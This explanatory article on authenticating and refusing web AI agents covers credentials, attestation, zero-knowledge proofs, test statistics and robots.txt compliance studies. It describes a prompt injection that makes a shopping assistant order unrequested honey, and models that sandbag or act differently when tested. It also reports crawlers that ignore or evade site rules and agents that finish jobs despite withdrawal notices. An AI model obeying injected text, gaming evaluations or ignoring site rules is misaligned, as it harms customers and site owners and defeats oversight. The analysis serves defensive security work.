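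The protection depends on how scarce Endorsements are. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new Credential allows 100 pages a day. To copy a million pages in a day, a program needs 10,000 Credentials, and therefore 10,000 Endorsements. If each Endorsement requires a $5 subscription, the total cost is $50,000. But if people earn Endorsements by browsing normally and sell them for 10 cents each, the cost falls to $1,000.

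rud.is (2026) calls this token farming, and warns that the likely remedy is to demand proof from approved hardware. That would bring back the main objection to Web Environment Integrity, Google's abandoned plan for checking visitors' software. Mozilla wants to avoid that outcome and designed PACT to accept many kinds of scarcity. But if a Moderator treated Endorsements from strong Anchors better than those from weak ones, it would reveal which Anchor the visitor used. It therefore has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, which in practice means one low enough for the weakest Anchor it trusts. Moderators that want to be generous to newcomers will have a reason to accept only the strictest Anchors.

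Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* raises a different problem, which is that attackers can arrive without a token and look the same as honest visitors whose browsers don't support PACT. Prosopo sells bot detection, so it benefits if PACT is not enough. It also says the tokens depend on device attestation, which doesn't match Mozilla's design, but its point about missing tokens holds either way. Apple had not joined the project, so Safari users could be among the visitors without tokens.

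Mozilla would let people without a suitable Endorsement earn a Credential through existing methods such as solving CAPTCHAs or opening an account. This avoids locking them out, but it also lets attackers get a Credential by solving CAPTCHAs, which Mozilla says no longer work.

Mozilla says many details of PACT are unsettled and the whole system still needs a rigorous privacy and security analysis. In August 2026 Microsoft began testing a similar feature in an early version of Edge, according to Prosopo. The feature lets someone who has solved a CAPTCHA on one participating site skip the CAPTCHA on another.

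### What the card networks add

Payment companies are building on Web Bot Auth. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use the protocol to authenticate shopping agents (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*). Cloudflare (2025) announced that American Express would use it too.

The card networks also approve agents themselves. A small grocer can't practically investigate every assistant that turns up at its checkout, but it already deals with the card networks and can use their judgement of which agents are legitimate. This helps only when the agent is ready to pay, since a program that copies the grocer's prices never reaches the checkout. It also gives the networks a say in which assistants can shop.

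### Anonymity and the power of list-keepers

According to Cloudflare, a system can have any two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, but not all three. The ordinary web is decentralised and mostly anonymous, so blocked visitors can often return under another identity. Agents that use Web Bot Auth give up anonymity. PACT is meant to combine anonymity with accountability, which Cloudflare says will probably require rules and somebody to enforce them.

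A large company loses very little by giving up anonymity. Its key identifies the company, and millions of customers send requests under it. But when someone builds her own assistant and only she uses its key, the key identifies her at every site she visits. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals for this reason. She could send unsigned requests and be treated as an unknown caller, or go through a larger company's service, which would then see what she does.

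Signing also helps small developers, who can publish a key for almost nothing, while buying dedicated network addresses takes money and expertise. But a shop that has never heard of the developer learns little from its signature, so the shop is likely to consult a list of agents that somebody else has checked.

Cloudflare keeps two of the most important lists, one for verified bots, which work for the company that runs them, and one for signed agents, which take instructions from users. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* reports that developers have to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic to qualify. Cloudflare removes agents that stop sending traffic and restores them when they resume. The article describes these rules as sensible quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but also as gatekeeping. A new assistant may struggle to reach the required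 volume if websites block it for not being on the list.

Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* introduces BotBase, a wider directory that also covers badly behaved agents. Agents that abuse Cloudflare's trust lose their verified status. Because so many websites use Cloudflare, losing that status could harm an assistant far more than being refused by one shop.

In its own post about anonymous credentials, Cloudflare warns that a system that lets people prove something can turn into one that requires them to prove it. As a test, it proposes that anyone should be able to build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web. Cloudflare says the work should stop if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

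The same test would suit lists of agents. Meunier and Major's protocol doesn't require a central list, and Cloudflare has published a format that lets anyone compile one. A grocer could combine several lists or make its own exceptions, but it may not, since most grocers would rather leave the job to the company that already filters their traffic.

### A valid signature from an unsafe agent

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature proves that somebody with a key from that directory signed the message. It does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. A scammer can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If websites block that address, the scammer can set up another, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this.

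In July, Hugging Face detected an intrusion but had to wait for OpenAI to come forward to learn its source. If the intruding models had signed their requests, Hugging Face could have traced them immediately. But an agent can break into a company's systems without signing its requests, and Meunier and Major wrote the signature protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

An honest agent with a valid signature can also do harm. Suppose a product page contains a hidden instruction to buy ten jars of honey, and the customer's assistant obeys it. The grocer can check that the signature is genuine, that the customer authorised the assistant to buy food, and that the total is under £80, and still send her honey she didn't ask for.

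## Can an agent prove how it will behave?

To avoid shipping unwanted honey, the grocer would have to know more about the assistant itself than a signature can show. A careful platform might want evidence on seven points, which run roughly from easy to hard:

1. Who developed the agent. A signed request is enough for this.
2. Which version of the model it runs. The model is a fixed file with a fingerprint, but the file sits on somebody else's computer.
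3. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before any customer types a word. Developers often keep these secret and can change them in seconds.
4. Its permissions. An agent can pick up new tools halfway through a task, so a list from the start of the task may be out of date by the end.
5. Whether its safety filters are on. These are programs that check what the agent reads and does, and they only help if they ran on this particular request.
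6. How it did in tests. The platform needs to know that the test was fair, and that the agent now calling is the one that took it.
7. How it will behave from now on.

Everything down to the test results is a present or past fact that somebody could in principle verify, but future conduct can only be predicted. The methods below verify the facts fairly well. Most problems arise when people treat a verified fact as proof of how an agent will behave.

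### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is the usual method for checking the model, the prompt and the filters. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that shields running code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm have TEE designs, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, and Amazon rents out its own version, Nitro Enclaves.

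Suppose the developer of the grocery assistant runs it in a TEE in a data centre, and the grocer wants to know what is running inside the TEE.

1. The developer loads the assistant into the TEE: its code, its system prompt and the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.
2. The TEE computes a hash of what it has loaded, to serve as a fingerprint.
3. The grocer sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
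4. The hardware signs the hash and the challenge together, using a key that the developer cannot read. The result is an attestation report.
5. The grocer checks that the signature leads back to the chip's maker, and that the report contains the number it sent.
6. The grocer looks for the hash on its list of approved versions, and admits the assistant if it finds a match.

Like the nonce in a signed request, the challenge stops the developer from reusing an old report after swapping in a different model.

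Model weights are often too large to load at the start. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by starting a small program that the hardware has measured. That program receives the weights and hashes them, and the hardware then signs this second hash too.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured about 98 milliseconds to produce a report using Amazon's hardware and 5 milliseconds to check one.

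The approved list is harder. If the assistant's software is open source, the grocer can build it from the public code, compute the hash and compare. The developer of a commercial assistant won't publish its weights, so the grocer has to rely on someone else to say what a given hash stands for. Google uses attestation in its Private AI Compute service, where a server gets its credentials only after its report matches Google's internal reference values, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. This protects the service against tampering, but an outsider can't repeat the check without those values.

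Many agents can't produce an attestation report because they don't run in a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), this is true of most models that developers offer over the internet. As a fallback, the paper proposes running the declared model again on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, which requires the provider's cooperation.

### What one changed word does to the hash

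Even a tiny change to a file produces an unrelated hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a string beginning e4c4d8f3.

A system prompt works the same way. If the developer changes "ask the customer before paying" to "tell the customer before paying", the grocer receives a hash that isn't on its list. The grocer can tell that something has changed, but not what. Correcting a spelling mistake alters the hash as thoroughly as deleting a safety rule, so the grocer has to refuse both or ask the developer to explain. A developer that adjusts its prompt every week would need every shop to add a new entry to its list each time.

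The hash covers only what the developer loaded, and much of what shapes an assistant's behaviour arrives later. The assistant may call a price comparison service on another company's computers, and the hash covers the code that makes the call but not what the service sends back. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* points out that an attested agent can also silently acquire new tools. After six months with one customer, the assistant may have pages of notes about her, yet its hash is the same as on the first day. The product pages it reads can also change what it does. The assistant that bought the honey would have passed attestation both just before it read the hidden instruction and just after it obeyed.

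Even the model can be outside the TEE. In Jin and colleagues' prototype, the agent ran on GPT-5.1, which their program reached over the internet. The report could establish which service the program called and how it protected the connection, but anyone relying on the report had to trust that the service was really running GPT-5.1.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

Jin and colleagues tried to stop developers from advertising a safety filter and then skipping it. They put an open-source filter in a TEE, inside a wrapper program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. The developer adds its own agent, which stays private. For each reply, the hardware signs a report that covers the wrapper, the filter and a hash of the user's message and the agent's answer.

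The researchers tested their system by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. Running inside the TEE made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. It also needed a machine with far more memory, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

The filter was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Llama Guard 3, one of the two filters Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. So a grocer could have flawless evidence that the filter had checked an unsafe message, and there would still be a nearly even chance that the filter had missed it. The filter also has to be open source for outsiders to recognise its hash, so a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues say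 that nobody should advertise their method as proof of safety.

### Checking an agent that another organisation runs

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that call each other across organisations. In this design, a developer writes the agent's approved model, tool list and prompt hash into its identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running. The receiving organisation compares the report with the token and refuses the request if they differ.

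They tested the approach in a simulation of eight organisations with 14 kinds of attack. They ran each attack three times in each of five wordings on each of five models. With all the defences on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, or from 40% to 80% on the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before. The checks added 174 microseconds to a request, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer.

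The results for each type of attack are more informative than the total. Attestation raised the share of model-swapping attacks that failed from 0% to 100%. For attacks that altered the system prompt, the hash check raised it from 27% to 100%. But for prompt injection, the attack that led to the honey sale, the malicious instruction is in the data that an agent reads, and the share only went from 51% to 52%.

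Several things limit how far a shop could rely on this. The report comes from the computer that hosts the agent, without protected hardware, so a dishonest host can report the approved hash. The models tested were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini. The experiments checked the agent that answers a request, at the organisation that runs it, whereas a grocer needs to check the agent that calls. The released software extends the check to calling agents, but Nguyen and Husain took their measurements on the simulation.

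Permissions are easier to handle than the list at the start of this section suggests, at least within the grocer's own systems. One rule in the simulation barred agents from changing records at an outside organisation's request. It raised the share of such attacks stopped from 16% to 71% without needing any evidence about the outside agent. A grocer can likewise refuse any order above £80, whatever software the assistant runs, but it can't control what the assistant may do with the customer's email.

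### Binding a test result to the hash

A hash tells the grocer that the assistant is version 4.2, but the grocer may have no idea whether version 4.2 is any good. Schnabl and colleagues attach test results to the hash, so that a platform can approve versions by score:

1. The developer and an auditor each check that a TEE is running a program they have both agreed on.
2. The developer sends the TEE its model and the auditor sends the test, both in encrypted form. Neither can read the other's files.
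3. The TEE hashes the model, the test code and the test questions, runs the test and computes a single score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to those hashes, and the TEE publishes it in a public log.
5. Later, a customer uses the model in another TEE, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and the score.

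A developer therefore can't submit one model for testing and sell another. It also can't train the model on the test questions, because it never sees them.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's hardware and answered 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words, usually) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor without a TEE. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype, 48 times the 12 cents it cost on the ordinary processor.

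Most of that gap comes from using a general-purpose processor. The same work on such a processor without a TEE cost $2.61, so the TEE roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished version, running on graphics processors with their own protection, to cost as little as five times as much as an ordinary one.

The design lets a developer have a compressed copy of a model tested and offer the score as evidence about the full model. In the experiment, the compressed model got 51.4% of the questions right on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so a copy's score is only a rough guide to the original. The design also starts each customer's session with an empty memory, which keeps the running model close to the tested one. But an assistant that remembers last week's groceries can't start with an empty memory, so a certifier would have to decide what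 memories to give it during the test.

### When the protected hardware fails

All of these reports can be trusted only as far as the chip that signs them. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the protection on the latest Intel and AMD server processors. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run most of the AI workloads in question.

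The manufacturers mostly declined to treat this as a fault. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. According to noze, Nvidia's white paper on its H100 processor also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. In December 2025, AMD did release fixes for a different flaw that needs physical access, though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that flaw is also outside the threat model. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another physical attack, which could forge attestation reports on Intel hardware.

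The manufacturers' position makes sense for the customer they had in mind, a company that rents a server in a building the cloud provider guards and wants to keep its data from the machine's other users. But when a grocer checks an assistant, the person with physical access to the server may be the developer whose claims the grocer wants to check. The report is much weaker evidence if the developer owns the server than if the developer rents it from a large cloud company, where forging a report would take that company's help or a break-in.

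So a grocer might decide to accept reports only from machines in a large provider's data centre, although a report identifies a machine's software and not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to its connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. An IETF working group is now using mathematical verification as it writes the standards.

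Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that a platform can choose which maker to trust. But the developer then has to put its model in every one of those TEEs, and a single broken one is enough to leak it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs, which need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model and without relying on any hardware. The guarantee comes from mathematics. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main parts:

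1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. The developer writes out the model's calculation as a very long list of equations in whole numbers.
3. It runs the model on the customer's request and records every intermediate value.
4. It then proves that those values satisfy all the equations. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round the verifier picks a random number, the prover has to give an answer consistent with it, and the remaining problem halves in size. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a prover with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself in one of them.
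5. Some functions are awkward to express as equations. For these, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table that both sides accepted in advance.

The grocer can check the finished proof in seconds or less. Producing it takes far longer than running the model, partly because AI chips get their speed from small, imprecise numbers, while many of these proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, and these can take up much more space than the model.

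The time a proof takes varies greatly from one system to another. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, and one pass yields only the next token of an answer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers, at 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2 and 86 with Gemma 3, and a verifier needs between 1 and 3.7 seconds to check the result. Both models are tiny by current standards, with well under a billion parameters.

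The highest reported speed comes from Attestable, an Israeli startup profiled in Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. In August 2026 the company reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, on one graphics processor. According to noze, the system handles at most 16,000 tokens of context, a sixteenth of what the model can normally take, and rounds some of the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. Attestable also had not named its proof method, so outsiders could not judge how hard it would be to forge a proof.

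Suppose the grocery assistant generates 5,000 tokens while it places an order. The proof would take 58 minutes at DeepProve's rate for Gemma 3, or about a minute and a half at Attestable's rate. A customer might accept the shorter wait for a weekly shop, though the product pages the assistant reads could easily exceed 16,000 tokens.

Some methods need less computation but provide weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along one path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM's proof. However, each check covers only a small part of the calculation and discloses some of the weights.

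Cryptography can also support test results. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a fixed model scores on inputs an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input, the operations it covers took 131 seconds to prove. At that rate, 3,000 inputs would take four and a half days on one processor, which would be feasible for a certifier. But 512 tokens is only about 400 English words, and a shopping task takes many more.

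Prices will probably keep falling, perhaps far enough for routine use. The proof would still establish only that the approved model carried out its calculation correctly, which it did when the assistant read the hidden instruction and ordered ten jars of honey.

### What 3,000 clean tests allow

That leaves testing as the main evidence about future conduct, and there is a simple limit on how much it can establish.

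Suppose an assistant fails a fraction *p* of its tasks, where failing might mean obeying a malicious instruction. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

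*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a widely used assistant could still fail many times.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. The tests just can't show it.

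Running millions of tests is expensive but feasible. If each test used 5,000 tokens, 3,000 tests would cost about $870 at the prices Schnabl and colleagues measured in their TEE, and 3 million would cost about $870,000. On an ordinary graphics processor, 3 million tests would cost about $18,000. These prices are for a small model and exclude the work of creating millions of different tests.

In the invented Android example, Gemini obeyed a malicious calendar invitation once in 100 attempts and a competitor's assistant did so three times. By the same arithmetic, Gemini's failure rate has an upper bound of about 4.7%, so its true rate could be higher than the competitor's. With a limit of two failures in 100, luck would often decide which assistants passed. If "adequately hardened" is defined by a failure rate, the certifier will need far more than 100 attempts to measure it.

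Luck matters even more if developers can resubmit. An assistant that fails an average of one task in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If its developer submits it 20 times, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. This can happen even to an honest developer, because small changes between submissions may look like improvements. A public log of results helps only if it includes the failures.

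### Why even this bound is too generous

The formula assumes that each test is an independent sample of the tasks the assistant will later be given, so ten versions of the same malicious invitation with different dates don't count as ten tests. A more serious problem is that some of the people who write text that the assistant will read want it to fail.

If one wording in 100,000 always makes the assistant obey, a certifier that tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 97% chance of missing it and passing the assistant. An attacker can search deliberately, and once he finds a wording that works, he can put it on every page he controls. The assistant will then fail on all of those pages, so its clean test record is accurate for ordinary pages but gives no protection against him.

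Updates are just as damaging. Strictly, a new model or prompt resets *n* to zero. A certifier might reasonably give some credit for the old version's record, but Reid and colleagues note that agents built on language models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording. Results also transfer poorly between models. In Nguyen and Husain's experiments, the same prompt injection attack was never stopped on two of the models and was stopped 93% of the time on another. Attestation does at least reveal an update, because the hash changes, unless an outside provider hosts the model and replaces it without notice.

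The bound also fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a model could equally behave better in tests than it normally does. The bound from 3,000 clean results would then apply only to its behaviour in tests, not in the shop. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, but making them hard to distinguish from real orders would. Keeping the questions secret might also help, which is one advantage of running the audit in a TEE.

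A platform can also watch what the agent does instead of trying to predict it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) takes this approach for agents on shared supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within constraints derived from the job somebody authorised. A grocer could do something similar by comparing the basket with the customer's instructions and asking her about the honey. This works only for rules that someone thought to write and actions the grocer can see, so the grocer would not notice the assistant forwarding her emails.

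The evidence for each property therefore comes with something that the platform still has to trust:

| Property | Evidence available | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A signed request | That the developer has kept its key safe and means well |
| Model version | An attested hash, or a zero-knowledge proof at some cost in time | Whoever says which model the hash stands for; with attestation, also the chip's maker and whoever guards the server |
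| System prompt | An attested hash | That the instructions are sensible, unless the developer discloses them |
| Permissions | Limits that the platform enforces itself, and an attested list of tools | Tools the agent acquires later, and its access to other services |
| Safety filters | An attested report that covers the filter and each reply | That the filter catches what matters |
| Test results | A signed score tied to hashes of the model and the test | That the tests resemble real use, and that the log includes earlier failures |
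| Future conduct | An upper bound from tests, and checks on actions as they happen | That attackers, updates and recognised tests have not made the bound meaningless |

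## Does refusing agents reduce harm?

No test or report can settle how an agent will behave, so some refusals will be mistakes. Whether they are worth making depends on how much harm refusal prevents, and this is hard to find out. Suppose the grocer shuts out an assistant that someone is using to test stolen card numbers, and the fraudulent orders stop. Four different things could have happened:

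- The thief gives up, and there is less card fraud in total. To show this, someone would have to compare fraud across many shops before and after the refusals, ideally with chance deciding which shops started first.
- The thief moves to a shop with weaker checks. In that case, fraud would rise at shops without the rule as it fell at the grocer.
- The assistant comes back under another name or poses as a person. The grocer would see less traffic from declared agents and more undeclared traffic with the same pattern of orders.
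- The developer changes the assistant so that it won't test cards. Its next version should then do better on tests the grocer doesn't run, and should improve more than similar assistants that nobody refused.

The grocer's own fraud figures could look the same in all four cases, at least at first. Companies that sell blocking usually publish a count of blocked requests, which is no help in distinguishing the cases either.

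### Do bots obey robots.txt?

Researchers have mostly measured the weakest form of refusal, the request in a robots.txt file. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested it at Duke University by putting four versions of the file on one busy university website for two weeks each. The original version had almost no restrictions. In the others, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, to stay within one folder, or to stay out entirely. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the two strictest versions.

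| Type of bot | Waited 30 seconds | Stayed in the folder | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers (browsers that a program runs without a window) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

On average, compliance fell as the rules became stricter, but it varied widely between companies. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot fully complied with both of the stricter robots.txt files, while ByteDance's Bytespider's compliance rates were 0% and 3%. BrightEdge, which had promised to respect robots.txt, ignored the full ban.

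The percentages in the first column overstate compliance because many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before they were asked to. The figures for AI assistants match those of a single bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, so they are weak evidence about assistants in general. In the full-ban test, 15 of the 47 bots never fetched the file, so they could have received the new rule only by some other route.

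A year later, the results for ChatGPT-User were quite different. PPC Land (2026) reports measurements for the first half of 2026 by TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licences. TollBit looked at AI page fetchers, which load a page because a user has just asked a question. About 15% of those it identified had reached pages that European websites had told them to avoid. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the sites that had named it in their instructions.

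In December 2025, between the two studies, OpenAI removed from its documentation a statement that ChatGPT-User complied with robots.txt. OpenAI now says that the file may not apply when a user has asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its fetcher, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all of its bots obey it. The two studies measured different things on different sites, so they can't show how much of the change came from OpenAI's new policy. TollBit also counts every visit to a forbidden page as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to obey the file.

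A low count in TollBit's data doesn't prove that a bot behaves well either, because a bot can only break a website's rule if the website names it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

Neither study measured harm. If a user asks for a soup recipe and an assistant reads a page that the website forbids it to read, the assistant has broken the site's rule but may have hurt nobody. The studies show that a request alone works on some companies' bots but not others, and that a company can change its mind.

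Asking bots to leave can also harm the sites that do it. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The drop also appeared in data on human browsing, so the missing bots don't fully explain it.

### A notice that asks an agent to withdraw

A robots.txt file is poorly suited to an agent that has already logged in to a server. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a "Recuse Signal" for this situation. The server includes a line of text in a fixed format in its ordinary replies, followed by an explanation in plain English. The "deny" version tells the agent to disconnect and report the notice to its operator.

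The main experiment gave five AI models 20 attempts each at a harmless job, checking how much disk space a server had left. The login worked, and the notice was the only obstacle. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55%. Together, the four withdrew in 82.5% of attempts. The fifth model, Llama 3.3, usually failed to connect or to register the notice. Without a notice, agents finished the job in 98 of 100 attempts, so the notice caused the withdrawals.

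No agent withdrew when a milder notice asked it to slow down or take note of a warning, so the agents weren't simply withdrawing from anything that looked official. But the slow-down notice had no measurable effect on their pace, and no agent told its operator about the warning.

In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to the grocery case, the researcher told GPT-4o that the server's owner had authorised the check. It then continued in four out of five attempts despite the notice, though GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew. Shopping assistants nearly always have the customer's authorisation, so the 82.5% may be too high for shops. Most of these models were also well behind the best available when the paper appeared, and a newer model might respond differently when a server's notice conflicts with its instructions.

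Stopping an agent halfway through a job was harder. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini stopped in any of 40 attempts. In half of these, the notice came as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it but finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 attempts in the same set-up.

A separate program that watched for the notice and shut the agent down worked in all 120 attempts across six models. Without it, the same models stopped 23% of the time. But the program has to run wherever the agent runs, so the developer or the customer could install it but the grocer couldn't.

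Munirathinam is clear that the signal is not a security measure. An agent with a working login that ignores the notice "proceeds untouched".

### Agents that hide or go elsewhere

In 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler and removed the crawler from Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Cloudflare said that Perplexity had tried to reach pages on websites that had opted out, and that when those websites blocked its named crawler, it used a browser name that made it look like Chrome on a Mac. Perplexity disputed the findings.

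The Duke researchers looked for a different disguise, in which a bot uses the name of a more welcome one. They found signs of this for 18 well-known bot names. Few visits were suspicious (33 of the 9,103 under Googlebot's name, for example), but the university had already filtered out some impostors before the researchers saw the traffic. Their method relied on unusual network addresses, so some of the suspected impostors may have been genuine.

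Refusal also gives honest agents a reason to hide. Cloudflare makes a similar point about search engines. Websites can't realistically block an established search company, so that company can also collect training data with the crawler it uses for search. This gives newcomers trying to catch up an incentive to be evasive.

Even when a website blocks the right bot, the block gives the bot's developer useful information. If the website always answers with the same error, the developer can keep making small changes until the error disappears, which Cloudflare calls the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". Cloudflare's planned remedies include answering suspected bots at random and giving them false prices. For an honest assistant that the website had misjudged, these would be worse than a plain refusal, because an assistant that gets an error can tell the customer to order by hand, but one that gets a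 false price may pass it on to her. A third option is to put honest agents in a queue, which protects the website from overload and still lets them in.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a refused agent moves to a weaker platform. The closest evidence is about which sites AI crawlers may read. In a 2025 study that Munirathinam cites, 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Crawlers that obey these rules will read relatively more misinformation, but the study did not measure what AI systems then told people.

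### Scoring bots after they get in

A platform could also admit an agent and watch what it does. On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a system that checks whether verified bots follow websites' preferences. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, the system checks whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down after a website returns error 429 ("too many requests").

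Cloudflare turns these observations into a "trust band", a range that reflects how consistently the bot has behaved over time. It plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose the band below which they treat a bot's traffic differently. It has given no date for that. Until then, a falling score harms only a bot's reputation, unless Cloudflare removes the bot from the verified list.

A graded score has an advantage over a ban because a developer can lose a little access for a small fault and earn it back. But the two measures cover only a narrow part of good conduct. An assistant could obey a hidden instruction to buy ten jars of honey, or pass a customer's address to a stranger, and still keep its score if it browsed at an acceptable speed and stayed on permitted pages. The system also leaves out bots that never applied for verification, including most of those a shop would worry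 about.

If Cloudflare publishes the bands for some months before customers can act on them, researchers could test whether bots behave better once a low score leads to refusal. They would need to check that badly behaved bots hadn't just left the programme and returned anonymously.

### What email blocklists achieved

Email has used shared refusal since the late 1990s, and its record is much longer than anything available for AI agents. A blocklist works like this:

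1. A list-keeper such as Spamhaus collects the network addresses of machines that send spam. One method is to set up mailboxes that no real person uses, so that anything arriving there is unwanted.
2. A machine at the address 192.0.2.25 tries to deliver a message to the grocer's mail server.
3. The grocer's server reverses the address and looks up 25.2.0.192, followed by the list's own domain name, in the directory that normally translates website names into network addresses.
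4. If the address is on the list, the reply is a code such as 127.0.0.2, and the grocer's server rejects the message, usually before it has received the text. If there is no entry, delivery continues.
5. An honest sender finds out from the rejection notice and can ask the list-keeper to remove the address.

Checking a sender's address against a blocklist takes a fraction of a second and lets a small business use spam reports from all over the world. For *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster (2006) collected more than 10 million spam messages over 17 months. About 80% came from addresses on at least one of eight blocklists. A server using all eight could therefore have rejected most of its spam by address alone, but it would also have rejected legitimate mail from any address that one of the lists included by mistake.

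Blocklists protected inboxes but did not put spammers out of business. Spam still makes up nearly half of all email, according to industry estimates. Spammers responded by sending from hijacked home computers, whose addresses had no record of abuse, and by changing addresses faster than the lists were updated.

A broader refusal in November 2008 shows how harm can be displaced. Two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers used its machines to control huge networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost overnight, but returned to its old level about four months later, after the spammers had found other hosts. The refusal prevented a great deal of spam in the meantime, but anyone who stopped measuring that December would have wrongly concluded that the problem was largely solved.

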